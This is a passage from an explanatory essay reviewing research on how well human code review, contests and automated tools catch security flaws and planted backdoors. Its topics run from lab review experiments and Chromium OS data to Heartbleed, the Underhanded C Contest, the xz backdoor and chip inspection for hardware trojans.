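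The one uninstructed reviewer who found the password in the log had a similar advantage. They worked at a bank that sent its staff warnings about logging sensitive information.

This kind of familiarity seems to matter more than years of professional experience, which made no significant difference in either experiment once the researchers accounted for other factors. Developers who said they considered vulnerabilities when writing their own code were better at finding the input flaws in the vacation code and the password in the log. Braz and colleagues tested many factors, so one or two would look significant by chance, but this habit was significant in both experiments.

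Specialists may do better still. While preparing the registration code, the researchers asked two security engineers to read it before looking at the checklist, and each found both flaws. Two people are too few to estimate a detection rate, but their success shows that the flaws were not unreasonably hard to find, and that a company might gain more from sending risky changes to a specialist than from asking another general developer to approve them.

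### Whether volunteers understate professionals at work

The volunteers arguably had little reason to try hard. Their reward was a five-dollar donation to charity, they had never seen the code before, and approving it would have no bad consequences. Braz and colleagues accept that developers may pay more attention when they review their own projects, where the stakes are higher. Developers who know a system would also avoid some wrong assumptions. One participant, for example, let MD5 pass because they assumed the algorithm could be changed elsewhere in the software.

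Researchers have partly tested this objection in studies of people writing code. Naiakshina and colleagues asked 40 computer science students to program password storage, and told only half of them to make it secure. According to Braz and colleagues, 12 of the students given that instruction achieved at least some security, while none of the others stored the passwords securely. Students commonly said afterward that they would have done better for a real company, so Naiakshina and colleagues hired freelance developers for a similar job. The freelancers also tended to neglect security unless asked to consider it.

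In *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021) had freelancers review code for storing passwords. The freelancers said they felt responsible for security, but almost half of them wanted to release the insecure code. As in the other experiments, asking reviewers to pay attention to security made a significant difference. Payment alone doesn't seem to make reviews reliable, since Edmundson's reviewers were also hired for the job and their overall effectiveness was low.

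Engineers in industry did no better in a small experiment reported in *Large Language Models for Secure Code Assessment* (2024). Eleven engineers examined six short pieces of code, five of which contained a vulnerability, and had up to five minutes per piece to name any they found. They could search the internet but not use AI. The median participant got two of the six right, while another 11 engineers with an AI assistant had a median of six. The time limit was tight, and the code was in five programming languages, some of which participants may not have known well. But they knew they were looking for vulnerabilities, and most of the flaws were of well-known types.

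None of these people reviewed a system they worked on every day, so the objection still partly holds. Familiarity may well help, although reviewers in real projects also often miss SQL injection and cross-site scripting, according to research cited in *SeRe* (2026).

The experiments also made the reviewers' task easier than usual. The code was short, as in the inspection experiments, and included everything needed to understand the flaws, whereas a real vulnerability may depend on code that the reviewer never opens. The samples probably favored careful people too, since 357 of the 522 people who opened the registration experiment never finished it, and the researchers removed another 15 for reasons such as leaving no comments. It is therefore hard to say whether the measured rates are too low or too high for ordinary work. The effect of the instructions is more trustworthy than the rates,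 because random assignment gave every group the same artificial conditions.

More recent experiments have mostly studied code written with AI. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), researchers observed 14 sessions in which developers worked with AI coding assistants. Only two participants caught security problems that nobody had pointed out to them. One noticed immediately that a page for editing profiles took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether there were further security concerns. The other 12 participants either didn't check for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. Two of 14 is close to the 12 percent detection rate of the uninstructed reviewers in the registration experiment, though the sample is small and the task was different.

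Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between pairs of fixes for real vulnerabilities. Apart from correctness, participants preferred fixes that came with clear explanations, kept the program's existing functions and looked easy to install. The researchers then told participants that a human had written one fix and an AI the other, although AI models had written both. Some participants switched to the supposedly human fix. Both fixes in each pair had passed the relevant tests, so the experiment did not measure how often reviewers detect flaws, but it does show that what reviewers are told about who wrote a fix can change their choice.

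A warning may also help less when reviewers have already received bad advice from a source they trust. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which 76 people used a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had altered to recommend MD5. Warnings did not overcome the participants' reliance on its advice.

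## Security flaws that passed review in Chromium OS and OpenSSL

The reviewers in those experiments read short samples from systems they had never worked on. Large open-source projects keep public records of their reviews, so researchers can see which flaws reviewers stopped and which they let through in software the reviewers knew well.

### How modern code review works

A programmer who wants to change a program uploads the changed files and a description to a website such as GitHub or Gerrit. GitHub calls this submission a *pull request*. Reviewers see the old and new versions side by side and can attach a comment to any line. The programmer answers the comments or uploads a revised version, and this continues until the reviewers approve the change or the programmer abandons it.

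In Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, developers choose at least one reviewer for each change, ideally whoever last changed the same code. The person responsible for that part of the program must also approve the change by replying "LGTM" ("looks good to me").

Many projects review code less strictly than they claim. Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, found that only two of over 30 projects that claimed to review their code had records of reviewing every change. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites research in which 64.7 percent of pull requests received no comments and 18 percent received only "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). Some of that code was presumably fine, but an approval without comments doesn't show how much of the code the reviewer read.

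### What reviewers comment on

*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that at least half of reviewers' comments at Microsoft were about maintainability, meaning how easy the code will be to understand and change later. Only about 15 percent pointed to a possible defect.

The 15 percent is a share of comments. The share of fixes to how the program works seems somewhat higher among the changes that programmers make to their code during review. Beller and colleagues classified over 1,400 such changes in two projects and found that 19 to 31 percent, depending on the sample, affected how the program works. The most common changes were to the explanatory notes in the code.

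Neither figure measures the share of defects that reviewers find. *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, makes this point about the 15 percent. If 3 of the 20 comments on a change identify defects, the share of comments is 15 percent whether the reviewers found all 3 of the change's defects or only 3 of 30.

Comments about security are rarer still. Di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli (*A security perspective on code review*, 2016) read 1,155 comments by Chromium reviewers and judged that about 1 percent raised a security concern. Bosu, Carver and colleagues (*Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes*, 2014) searched 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects and identified 413 vulnerable changes, or about one in 650. At that rate, a reviewer who handled five changes a day would see one about every six months.

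In the same data, changes by less experienced contributors were 1.8 to 24 times as likely to be vulnerable. But the search for vulnerable changes relied on what came up in review, and reviewers may check newcomers' work more closely, which would exaggerate the difference.

### Flaws caught and missed in Chromium OS

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) examined which vulnerabilities get through review in Chromium OS, the open-source version of the operating system on Google's Chromebooks. It compared reviews that caught a vulnerability with reviews that missed one. This is a *case-control study*, a method medical researchers use to compare people who have a disease with people who don't.

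The researchers found the successful reviews by searching the comments on 404,878 review requests from 2011 to 2019 for 105 keywords, such as "overflow" and "race". The search returned 7,572 comments. They read these and kept 516 reviews in which a reviewer had pointed out a vulnerability and the author had acknowledged it or changed the code.

To find cases where reviewers had missed a security defect, the researchers started from 239 defects that the project later fixed. They used the version history to find which earlier changes had introduced the lines that each fix altered, and checked the results by hand. Some defects came from more than one change, so this produced 374 changes that reviewers had approved.

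Paul and colleagues did not pair each successful review with a similar failed one, as some case-control studies do. The two groups may therefore differ in ways unrelated to how well people reviewed, such as when the reviews took place.

The groups contained very different kinds of flaw. The table shows some of the 15 categories.

| Kind of flaw | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
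| Failure to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between tasks running at once | 109 | 13 |
| Wrong calculation, such as of a buffer's size | 65 | 17 |
| Reading or writing outside a memory buffer | 42 | 16 |
| Poor control over who can do what | 8 | 58 |
| Missing or faulty check on input | 9 | 72 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |
| Failure to verify that data is authentic | 0 | 13 |

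Paul and colleagues think reviewers catch flaws that are visible in a few lines. For example, the C function strcpy copies text without checking that it will fit, and an experienced reviewer can recognize the risk from the name alone. It is much harder to see that a program uses a resource after releasing it. One part of the program frees memory that another part, perhaps in a different file, goes on using. If the change under review touches only one of those files, the reviewer has to know about the other to notice the flaw.

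Some of the contrast probably comes from how the researchers collected the caught and missed flaws. Their keywords for finding caught flaws included "race", "strcpy" and "leak" but not "validate" or "cast", so a reviewer who wrote "please validate this value" could have caught a missing input check without appearing in the data. The missed flaws all came from bugs that the project had labeled as security problems. If reviewers missed a memory leak that only slowed the computer down, someone would probably have reported it as an ordinary bug, and it would not count as a miss.

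Paul and colleagues accept that their keywords may have missed some comments but don't expect this to affect the results. That seems too confident for a comparison between kinds of flaw. Still, missed comments are very unlikely to explain a gap as large as 9 of 81 against 53 of 53, and the result for input checks agrees with the laboratory finding that only 21 percent of reviewers noticed the unchecked number in the vacation code.

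The evidence on buffer errors is less consistent. Di Biase and colleagues report that reviewers of the Chromium browser tended to miss buffer overflows, among other flaws, but the Chromium OS reviewers caught 42 of the 58 buffer errors in the sample.

### Why 516 and 374 do not give a detection rate

The sample of 890 vulnerabilities, of which reviewers caught 516, cannot show what share reviewers catch in general, because the vulnerabilities were selected according to whether reviewers had caught them. The resulting 58 percent is therefore not a detection rate, even though it is close to the 57 percent average for formal inspections. Similarly, a medical study that recruits 500 people with diabetes and 400 without does not show that 56 percent of people have diabetes.

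The 58 percent figure depends on how the researchers searched and counted. It would be 68 percent if they had counted the 239 missed defects instead of the 374 changes that caused them. A longer keyword list would raise it further, and each old vulnerability found after 2019 lowers it.

A case-control study can still estimate odds ratios. Suppose reviewers in a sample caught 80 flaws and missed 20 in one kind of change, and caught 100 and missed 100 in another. The odds of a catch are 4 for the first kind and 1 for the second, so the odds ratio is 4. If the researchers found twice as many misses in both kinds of change, the odds would fall to 2 and 0.5, but the ratio would still be 4. This works only if the number of misses grows by the same factor in both.

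### Which reviews missed more

Paul and colleagues used a statistical model to find which features of a review were associated with catching a flaw. The number of directories, or folders, that a change touched had the strongest association, and reviewers were more likely to miss the flaw when there were more of them. A change spread across many directories often mixes several tasks, and the reviewer has to understand them all.

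Reviewers were more likely to catch flaws in changes labeled as bug fixes, with an odds ratio of 4.55. Paul and colleagues describe this as 4.55 times more likely, but like Braz and colleagues, they mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities. If reviewers caught half the flaws in other changes, an odds ratio of 4.55 would mean they caught 82 percent in bug fixes, or about 1.6 times as many. The label may make reviewers more alert, much as security instructions did in the laboratory, but bug fixes also tend to be short, which may explain some of the difference.

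Reviewers who had already reviewed the same file many times were more likely to catch a flaw, but those who had done more reviews overall were less likely to. Paul and colleagues suggest that frequent reviewers get tired or rush. Another explanation may be that projects send their hardest changes to their most experienced people. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) summarizes contrary research, which found more defects after release when the reviewers had less reviewing experience.

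There is better evidence that knowing the code helps reviewers. Czerwonka and colleagues report that at Microsoft, code authors found only 33 percent of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, but about 67 percent by the reviewer's third review of it. This supports the objection that the laboratory experiments underestimate what reviewers can do on their own projects.

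Longer reviews also caught more flaws, and Paul and colleagues advise against rushing. However, they measured the time from the start of the review to the final decision, which includes the time the code's author spends fixing and resubmitting it after a reviewer finds a vulnerability. Those fixes could account for all of the extra time.

The same problem affects the evidence on the number of reviewers. In the Chromium browser, di Biase and colleagues found early signs that reviews with more than two reviewers were better at finding security problems. But their lists of reviewers included people who joined after a review had begun, and some may have joined because a colleague had already spotted something. In Chromium OS, the number of reviewers made no significant difference.

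### Heartbleed

The best-known example of a missing input check is Heartbleed, a vulnerability in OpenSSL, the free library that many websites use to encrypt their connections. In 2011 Robin Seggelmann, a doctoral student in Germany, wrote a feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's main developers, reviewed the code and added it to the library on New Year's Eve.

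Neither of them noticed that the program trusted the stated length. An attacker could send a single byte, claim that it was about 64,000 bytes long, and receive that byte followed by whatever was next to it in the server's memory. This could include passwords or the server's secret encryption key. The fix added a few lines that ignore any message shorter than its stated length.

OpenSSL released the feature in March 2012, and the flaw became public in April 2014. Neel Mehta, a security researcher at Google, discovered it independently of engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon, who were improving a security testing tool at the time.

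The flaw caused no problems until someone entered a value that no honest user would enter, as with the unchecked number in the vacation code. Henson was an expert on the library, so expertise was not enough to catch the flaw in this case.

Heartbleed was an accident, unlike the backdoor that someone later hid in the compression tool xz. It is famous because it passed review and did so much damage, so it can't show how often OpenSSL's reviewers missed such flaws. The review process was also looser then than it is now. OpenSSL has since required outside contributors to submit pull requests and address reviewers' comments.

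### Concerns that reviewers raised in OpenSSL and PHP

For *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (2023), Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues collected 135,560 comments that reviewers made under this newer process. The comments came from 9,732 pull requests to OpenSSL and to PHP, a programming language for websites.

They looked for *coding weaknesses*, which are mistakes that could lead to a vulnerability. In samples of 400 comments from each project, weaknesses came up 21 to 33.5 times as often as explicit vulnerabilities. A reviewer can prevent an attack by asking for a missing check without mentioning security, so the 1 percent figure from Chromium probably understates how much reviewers contribute to security.

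The researchers used a standard list of 40 categories of weakness. For each category, software ranked the comments by how closely their wording matched the description, and a person read down the ranking until 50 comments in a row were irrelevant. As a check, the researchers read 400 of the remaining comments from each project and found five they should have included. They considered this insignificant, but at that rate the roughly 129,000 unread comments would contain about 800 more.

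Reviewers raised concerns in 35 of the 40 categories. However, memory errors and poor resource management accounted for only 4 to 9 percent of the concerns, compared with 17 to 29 percent of the projects' known vulnerabilities. Charoenwet and colleagues conclude that reviewers may not discuss some important weaknesses enough.

Other explanations are possible. Memory errors may be rare among weaknesses but unusually easy to exploit, in which case they would be a large share of vulnerabilities even if reviewers caught most of them. The review comments and the vulnerabilities also come from different code. The OpenSSL comments begin in September 2013, while the vulnerabilities are those reported from 2013 onward. Heartbleed was reported in that period, but Henson had reviewed the code almost two years before the first comment in the data.

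The most worrying finding is about what happened after a reviewer had noticed a problem. The ranges cover the two projects.

| Response to the concern | Share of concerns |
|---|---|
| The author tried to fix it | 39–41% |
| The author acknowledged it but did not fix it in that change | 30–36% |
| Discussion cleared it up and the reviewer dropped it | 14–26% |

The middle group includes concerns that the developers agreed to deal with in a separate change and others that they left alone because they could not agree on a solution. In 6 to 9 percent of all cases, the project accepted the code while the discussion was unresolved.

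*Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023) describes similar behavior in two other open-source communities, OpenStack and Qt. Developers left security defects in place mainly because they disagreed with the reviewer or thought the defect was not worth fixing yet.

Sometimes they will have been right, because not every weakness can be exploited. But an experiment would count these flaws as found, even though they remained in the program. A laboratory detection rate therefore overstates the share of flaws that review removes, unless authors fix everything reviewers find.

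### Whether more review leads to fewer defects

These records all concern individual flaws. In general, code that gets more review turns out better. The 2021 literature review cites Bavota and Russo, who found that unreviewed changes were more than twice as likely to introduce bugs as reviewed ones. It also cites Thompson and Wagner, who found that projects tended to have fewer bug reports, including security bug reports, when they reviewed more of their code and more people took part.

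If review caused all of the difference that Bavota and Russo found, it would prevent at least half of the changes that introduce bugs. That would be impressive for such a light process, and close to the average for formal inspections.

Comparing reviewed and unreviewed changes can mislead because nobody chose at random which changes to review. Developers may skip review for urgent repairs written in a hurry, which are more likely to be faulty. This makes review look more effective than it is. They may also skip it for trivial corrections that can hardly go wrong, which makes review look less effective. Projects that review everything probably also test more and have more experienced staff. The number of reported bugs also depends on how many people use the software.

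Authors may also write more carefully when they know a colleague will read their code. A count of the defects that reviewers find would not include this benefit. But the benefit depends on the author wanting the code to be good, so it does not protect against someone who hides a fault on purpose.

In *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security*, Thompson addressed some of these problems by comparing projects before and after they adopted code review. This removes the effect of any difference between projects that stays constant over time. Thompson found that adopting review may significantly reduce security problems in projects that already had many, but may also significantly increase the total number of issues filed.

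The first result could be partly an illusion. If a project adopts review after an unusually bad period, the next period will probably be better even if review has no effect. The increase in total issues doesn't necessarily count against review either, since a growing project is likely to adopt stricter procedures at about the time it attracts more users, and more users report more bugs. Separating these effects would require an experiment that randomly assigned changes to review, and few projects would be willing to leave important code unreviewed for that purpose.

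## Code written to deceive reviewers

A programmer who adds a fault on purpose can choose where to hide it and how it will look. Most of the evidence on how well reviewers find such faults comes from programming contests and the few known real attacks.

### The Underhanded C Contest

In 2004 Daniel Horn's *Obfuscated Vote Counting Contest* invited programmers to write code that appears to count votes correctly but doesn't. Horn cited "the current E-voting scandals" as an inspiration. The contest's web page, *The Obfuscated V contest*, allowed two kinds of entry. A program could always favor one candidate, or it could miscount only on election day.

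Scott Craver, who teaches information security at Binghamton University, was impressed that such a short program could fail on only one day, so that testing would miss the fault. His *FAQ* for the later Underhanded C Contest credits Horn with the idea. The contest ran from 2005 to 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015. Each year Craver set a simple task, and entrants had to complete it with innocent-looking code, written in the programming language C, that secretly did some harm. In 2008 they wrote programs that blacked out part of a picture but let an insider recover it. In 2013 they wrote programs that measured how closely two users of a social network were connected but secretly gave a stranger the access of a friend.

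Shorter and more readable entries scored higher because hiding a fault in them is harder. The winning programs of 2008, 2009 and 2013 had 55, 99 and 54 lines, according to *The 7th Underhanded C Contest is now Open* (Craver, 2014) and earlier posts. Extra length also arouses suspicion. Many entries were far too long or convoluted for the job (*How developing and disguising software bugs can help cybersecurity*, Christian Science Monitor, 2015).

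Entries also earned points if the fault, once discovered, could pass for an honest mistake. Craver's favorite example of a dangerous honest mistake came from Diebold voting machines. When reset, the machines checked that the vote total was zero, but not that each candidate had zero votes. One candidate could start with 500 votes and another with minus 500, giving the first a lead of 1,000. A reviewer who found this flaw could not tell from the code whether the programmer had introduced it deliberately.

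An attacker whose faults look like honest mistakes can try more than once. Suppose reviewers have an 80 percent chance of catching each hidden fault, independently of the others, and always assume the ones they catch were careless mistakes. A contributor who plants five such faults then has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.8⁵).

### A program to verify nuclear disarmament

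For the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, Craver worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that tries to reduce the danger from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In the contest's scenario, two countries have agreed to dismantle nuclear warheads, and each wants proof that the other is destroying real ones. A radiation scan would provide that proof but would also reveal secrets about the warhead's design. The countries therefore agree to use a computer program that compares the scan with a reference and outputs only yes or no.

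Entrants had to write the comparison so that the country under inspection could pass off a fake as real. The program had to work properly otherwise, so ordinary tests would not expose the trick. Entrants explained the trick in a separate file, which let the judges first read the code without knowing what was wrong with it.

*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) reports over 40 entries. About a third exploited the same quirk in how computers handle calculations with undefined results, and most of these did not make the short list. Some relied on contrived circumstances, and others left out a safety check that C programmers have learned to look for.

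Linus Åkesson won with a program of about 60 lines. Two of its files make different assumptions about how the computer stores certain numbers. Each file looks ordinary by itself, and Craver wrote that a reader who misses the mismatch will find nothing else suspicious. A country could use the flaw to pass off a fake containing only a little fissile material, without tampering with the computer. Reviewers of Chromium OS had similar trouble with accidental flaws that involved more than one part of the program.

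In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, the organization's vice president Page Stoutland warned that deceptive verification software could let states take credit for disarming without doing so. At the time, there were no standards for writing or reviewing arms control verification code. In the late 1970s, the mathematician Gustavus Simmons had already found that a system meant to verify the number of missiles under the SALT II treaty without revealing their positions could be used to transmit those positions secretly.

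### What the contest proves

The contest shows that some concealed faults look harmless even to competent readers who know a fault is there. Craver wrote that it wasn't easy to work out what was wrong with the more than 100 entries from 2008, and that one runner-up from 2013 still confused him. Reviewers at work get no such warning, and the experiments by Braz and colleagues suggest that a warning makes a large difference.

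The contest does not provide a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, because nobody asked a group of reviewers to sort malicious programs from honest ones. The entrants were also volunteers, and Craver published mainly the best entries. The closest estimate comes from Craver, who told the Christian Science Monitor that fewer than half of the entries would fool him in a real inspection. This is one expert's guess about his own performance, and it describes the typical entry, whereas a serious attacker would use the best one available.

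The contest was easier than real life for both entrants and judges. Entrants wrote a whole program and could arrange it to suit the trick, whereas someone attacking an existing project has to work with code that other people wrote. The judges usually had only a few dozen lines to search. Craver concludes in the Underhanded C Contest's FAQ that "we need more code review, not less." That makes sense for the clumsier entries, but it is less clear that more reviewers would catch the winning ones, since they might all overlook the same thing.

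### How many entries simple measures would expose

Wheeler (2020), in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, looked for ways to catch such code without relying on a person to spot it by reading. He did the study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US government. He had asked for the full set of Underhanded C entries but had not received it, so he used the 2004 vote-counting programs, two of which were his own. He excluded one published entry that contained no attack, leaving 40 programs.

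Wheeler listed 15 possible countermeasures and chose five simple ones to evaluate:

- a tool that detects misuse of memory while the program runs
- strict limits on macros, which are abbreviations that the computer expands before it translates the program
- a ban on names containing letters that people easily mistake for digits
- text editors that show comments in a different color, along with automatic reformatting so that comments can't conceal working code
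- the warnings that a compiler, the program that translates code for the machine, can give about risky code

| Result | Entries |
|---|---|
| At least one measure exposed the fault | 30 |
| A compiler warning should have exposed it but did not work properly | 1 |
| No measure exposed it, but the code would look suspicious to a reviewer | 6 |
| No measure exposed it and the code did not look suspicious | 3 |

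Wheeler called 30 out of 40 a remarkably high share for such simple measures, but he chose the measures after studying the entries. He accepted that this could seem unfair and said he only wanted to show that simple measures often work. He also did not run the memory tool on every program and relied partly on what it should detect. The larger problem is that attackers can run the same tools before submitting their code and change whatever the tools flag, so Wheeler suggested keeping some countermeasures secret. Attackers who evaded all five measures would still have fewer tricks to choose from, and reviewers could concentrate on the remaining ones.

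Wheeler's longer list included testing, but he did not measure its effect separately. He thought good tests could expose all the programs whose miscounting did not depend on the date. A program that miscounts only on election day will pass every earlier test unless the testers set the computer's clock to that date.

Wheeler also found that Horn's published explanations of four entries were wrong or misleading, or did not match the code. Even someone who knows that a short program is malicious, and has a hint about the reason, can fail to identify the fault. Wheeler found the later entries easier and thought training with such examples could help reviewers. But the entries ran from hardest to easiest, so he might have found the later ones easier even without practice.

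These measures would do little about faults in the underlying mathematics. Many winners of a separate cryptography contest used highly technical weaknesses of this kind, and Wheeler concluded that specialists have to review such code in depth. He was more hopeful about countering attackers in general, because they have to make code do one specific wrong thing while it appears to do the right thing. People who hide changes in chips face the same difficulty.

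### The xz backdoor

Unlike contest entrants, who have to get their code past a judge, a patient attacker may be able to become the person who approves the code. An attacker did this with XZ Utils, a set of free file-compression programs that many Linux systems depend on. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) dates the start of the attack to October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless improvement. Further useful contributions followed. In 2022, people unknown to the project began complaining that Collin was too slow and should hand the project over to someone else. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Many of the critics' email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, and Cox thinks someone probably invented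 them to put pressure on Collin. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly.

Jia Tan also weakened an automated check, Google's free OSS-Fuzz service, which looks for faults by feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs. In July 2023 Jia Tan requested that it stop testing a feature that the attack later used. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues report in *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) that software labeled the request as ready to accept because it came from someone responsible for xz, and that it was quickly approved.

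In February 2024 Jia Tan added a *backdoor*, a hidden way into a system, that let anyone with a particular key run commands on an affected server without logging in. Most of the malicious code was inside supposed test files containing data no person could read. Projects like xz often need such files, and xz's documentation had long stated that many of them had no readable source.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on some Linux systems were using too much processing power. He reports in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) that a rejected login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning on March 29, five weeks after the first backdoored release. Schneier writes in *XZ Utils Backdoor* that the backdoor was weeks away from entering Debian and Red Hat Linux, two major versions of the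 operating system. Some of their test versions already contained it.

An earlier warning had come at the beginning of March, when a testing tool reported memory errors in the new release. Jia Tan published a misleading fix for them, then removed the real cause by replacing the hidden code. The tool had worked, but people relied on the attacker to explain its results.

One case can't show how often such attacks succeed. Freund was not looking for a backdoor and said he was not a security researcher, so a backdoor that caused no delay might have gone undetected much longer. Lins and colleagues argue that security experts should assume other attacks of similar sophistication exist, including in commercial software whose source code outsiders can't read.

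### The source people read and the package they install

Anyone who wanted to review xz would have gone to its *repository*, the public record of the source code and every change to it. But the repository contained just part of the attack. Freund discovered that the instructions that activated the hidden code were only in the package Jia Tan prepared for distribution. When Linux distributors built xz from this package, those instructions added the backdoor to the finished program.

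Developers of C programs commonly prepare packages by hand and add files that help other people build the software, so a difference between the repository and the package was not suspicious in itself. The xz package contained many legitimate additions, and comparing it with the repository would have flagged the malicious file along with many harmless ones. However, the malicious file was an altered copy of a standard file, so comparing it with the standard version would have revealed the change if anyone had thought to do so.

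Lins and colleagues examined about 61 Debian packages that popular server programs depend on. Only 10 came directly from an archive that the hosting service generates automatically from the repository. They could not identify the exact origin of 9, and the rest came from separately prepared archives or other channels. A reviewer who reads the repository of one of those projects may therefore not see everything that goes into the installed program.

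The usual remedy for tampering is a *reproducible build*, a process that always produces the same program, bit for bit, from the same source. If a distributor's program differs from everyone else's, something went wrong after the source left the developer. Comparing the programs would expose an attacker who had broken into the distributor's computers.

Comparing independent builds would not have exposed the xz backdoor, because the package that distributors started from was already compromised. They would all have built the same backdoored program, and the matching results might have given them false confidence. The check would have helped only if it had also required the package itself to be reproducible from the repository, because the malicious instructions could not have been generated from it.

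Jia Tan could have responded by putting the instructions in the repository, where other people could have read them, though it is doubtful that anyone would have in a project with so few active developers. The rest of the attack was already in the repository, inside the unreadable test files. Lins and colleagues recommend storing the commands that generate such files instead of the files themselves, because reviewers could read the commands.

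### Comparing versions automatically

Some newer tools check updates for new behavior that has no good reason to be there. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) presents Foreman, a tool that limits which files each stage of a program's build may open. A rule against reading test files while compiling was enough to flag the two files that contained the xz backdoor. The rule does not depend on how the backdoor works, but the rule's designers already knew about the attack, as Wheeler did when he chose his countermeasures.

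*Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tested AI models by having them compare the compromised xz library with an earlier version. GPT-5 correctly classified the change as malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini classified it as benign when working from its own summary of the differences, but as malicious when working from GPT-5's summary. The xz attack was already famous when OpenAI released these models, so they may have recognized it.

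Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, tested a tool called Lily on a wider range of backdoors. Lily runs a new version of a program on many generated inputs for ten minutes. It raises an alarm if an input makes the new version, but not the old one, request an unusual combination of services from the operating system. On average, it detected 90 percent of backdoored changes and 83 percent of backdoored releases, and raised false alarms for 0.2 percent of safe changes and 4.3 percent of safe releases.

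These are proper detection rates, but they come from only 13 backdoored changes. The backdoors were known or artificial, and the people who wrote them were not trying to evade Lily. Kokkonis and colleagues think Lily would probably have stopped three real attacks, which do not include xz.

The false alarms could be manageable even if backdoors are very rare. Suppose one release in 10,000 contains one. Checking all 10,000 would raise about 430 false alarms, with an 83 percent chance of catching the backdoor. In the tests, Lily narrowed each report to fewer than a dozen lines, so maintainers would read about 5,000 lines to deal with every alarm. By comparison, a single release can change thousands or even millions of lines.

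## Searching chips for hidden changes

A manufactured chip should match its design exactly, so any difference is suspicious. This makes some kinds of *hardware trojan*, a malicious change to a chip's design or manufacture, easier to search for than a backdoor in a program. It is hard to find a backdoor by comparing two versions of a program, because the new version should differ from the old one.

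### From written design to finished chip

Engineers first describe a chip in a language that resembles a programming language. They specify which values the chip stores and how they change from one clock tick to the next. The description of a complete system on one chip can easily reach 100,000 lines.

Design software translates the description into *standard cells*, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple operation, such as reversing a signal. It then produces a *layout*, a file containing the position and shape of every cell and wire. Most design companies have no factory, so they send the layout to a *foundry*, a company that manufactures chips for others. The foundry uses the layout to make masks, which work like stencils for printing the circuit onto silicon.

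A trojan could enter at any of these stages. A dishonest engineer could write it into the description, or it could come with a block of circuitry the company bought from someone else. Someone could also alter the layout on its way to the foundry or after it arrives. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) states that a single person with access to the files could do this. Software updates can sometimes work around a faulty circuit, but nobody can remove it from a finished chip.

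### Forty changes among 3.4 million cells

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) tested how well inspectors can find changes made to a chip after its layout is finished. It used four chips that one of the researchers, Thorben Moos, had designed and sent out for manufacture during his doctoral research. The chips came from four generations of technology, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers (nm), and the 28 nm chip had the smallest features.

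The researchers could not add trojans to finished chips, so a "red team" instead altered the layout files at ten random places per chip. If the red team deleted a cell from the file, the real chip appeared to contain an extra one. A "blue team" then had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were.

The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer, which contains the cells. They took several thousand pictures with a scanning electron microscope and stitched them together. Software lined up the combined image with the layout and cut out a picture of every cell.

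To find added cells, the software searched places where the layout had only filler, which performs no operation, and looked for the bright spots made by *vias*, the vertical connections between a cell and the wiring above it. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with another that had the same label in the layout. The table gives the results from Puschner and colleagues.

| Chip | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
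|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes (92.5 percent) and raised 517 false alarms. Ruhr University Bochum's press release, *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023), instead gives 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. Its lower cell count may leave out filler cells. An All About Circuits article attributes all 500 to the three older technologies, but those chips had only 157.

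The sample of changes was small. The search found all 18 replaced cells on the three older chips, but a method that finds 85 percent of such changes would also find all 18 about one time in 20 (0.85¹⁸).

The analysis took only two to five hours per chip, and *Unlocking Hardware Security*, by Walendy, e7p and Becker, notes that ordinary computers are enough for it. The imaging requires a specialized laboratory and experts. Puschner and colleagues say the method scales to large chips, but they checked areas of only about one to two square millimeters. If imaging time grows in proportion to area, imaging a 28 nm chip of 100 square millimeters would take about five months with one microscope. Faster microscopes, or several at once, would shorten this.

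### Why comparison favors the inspector

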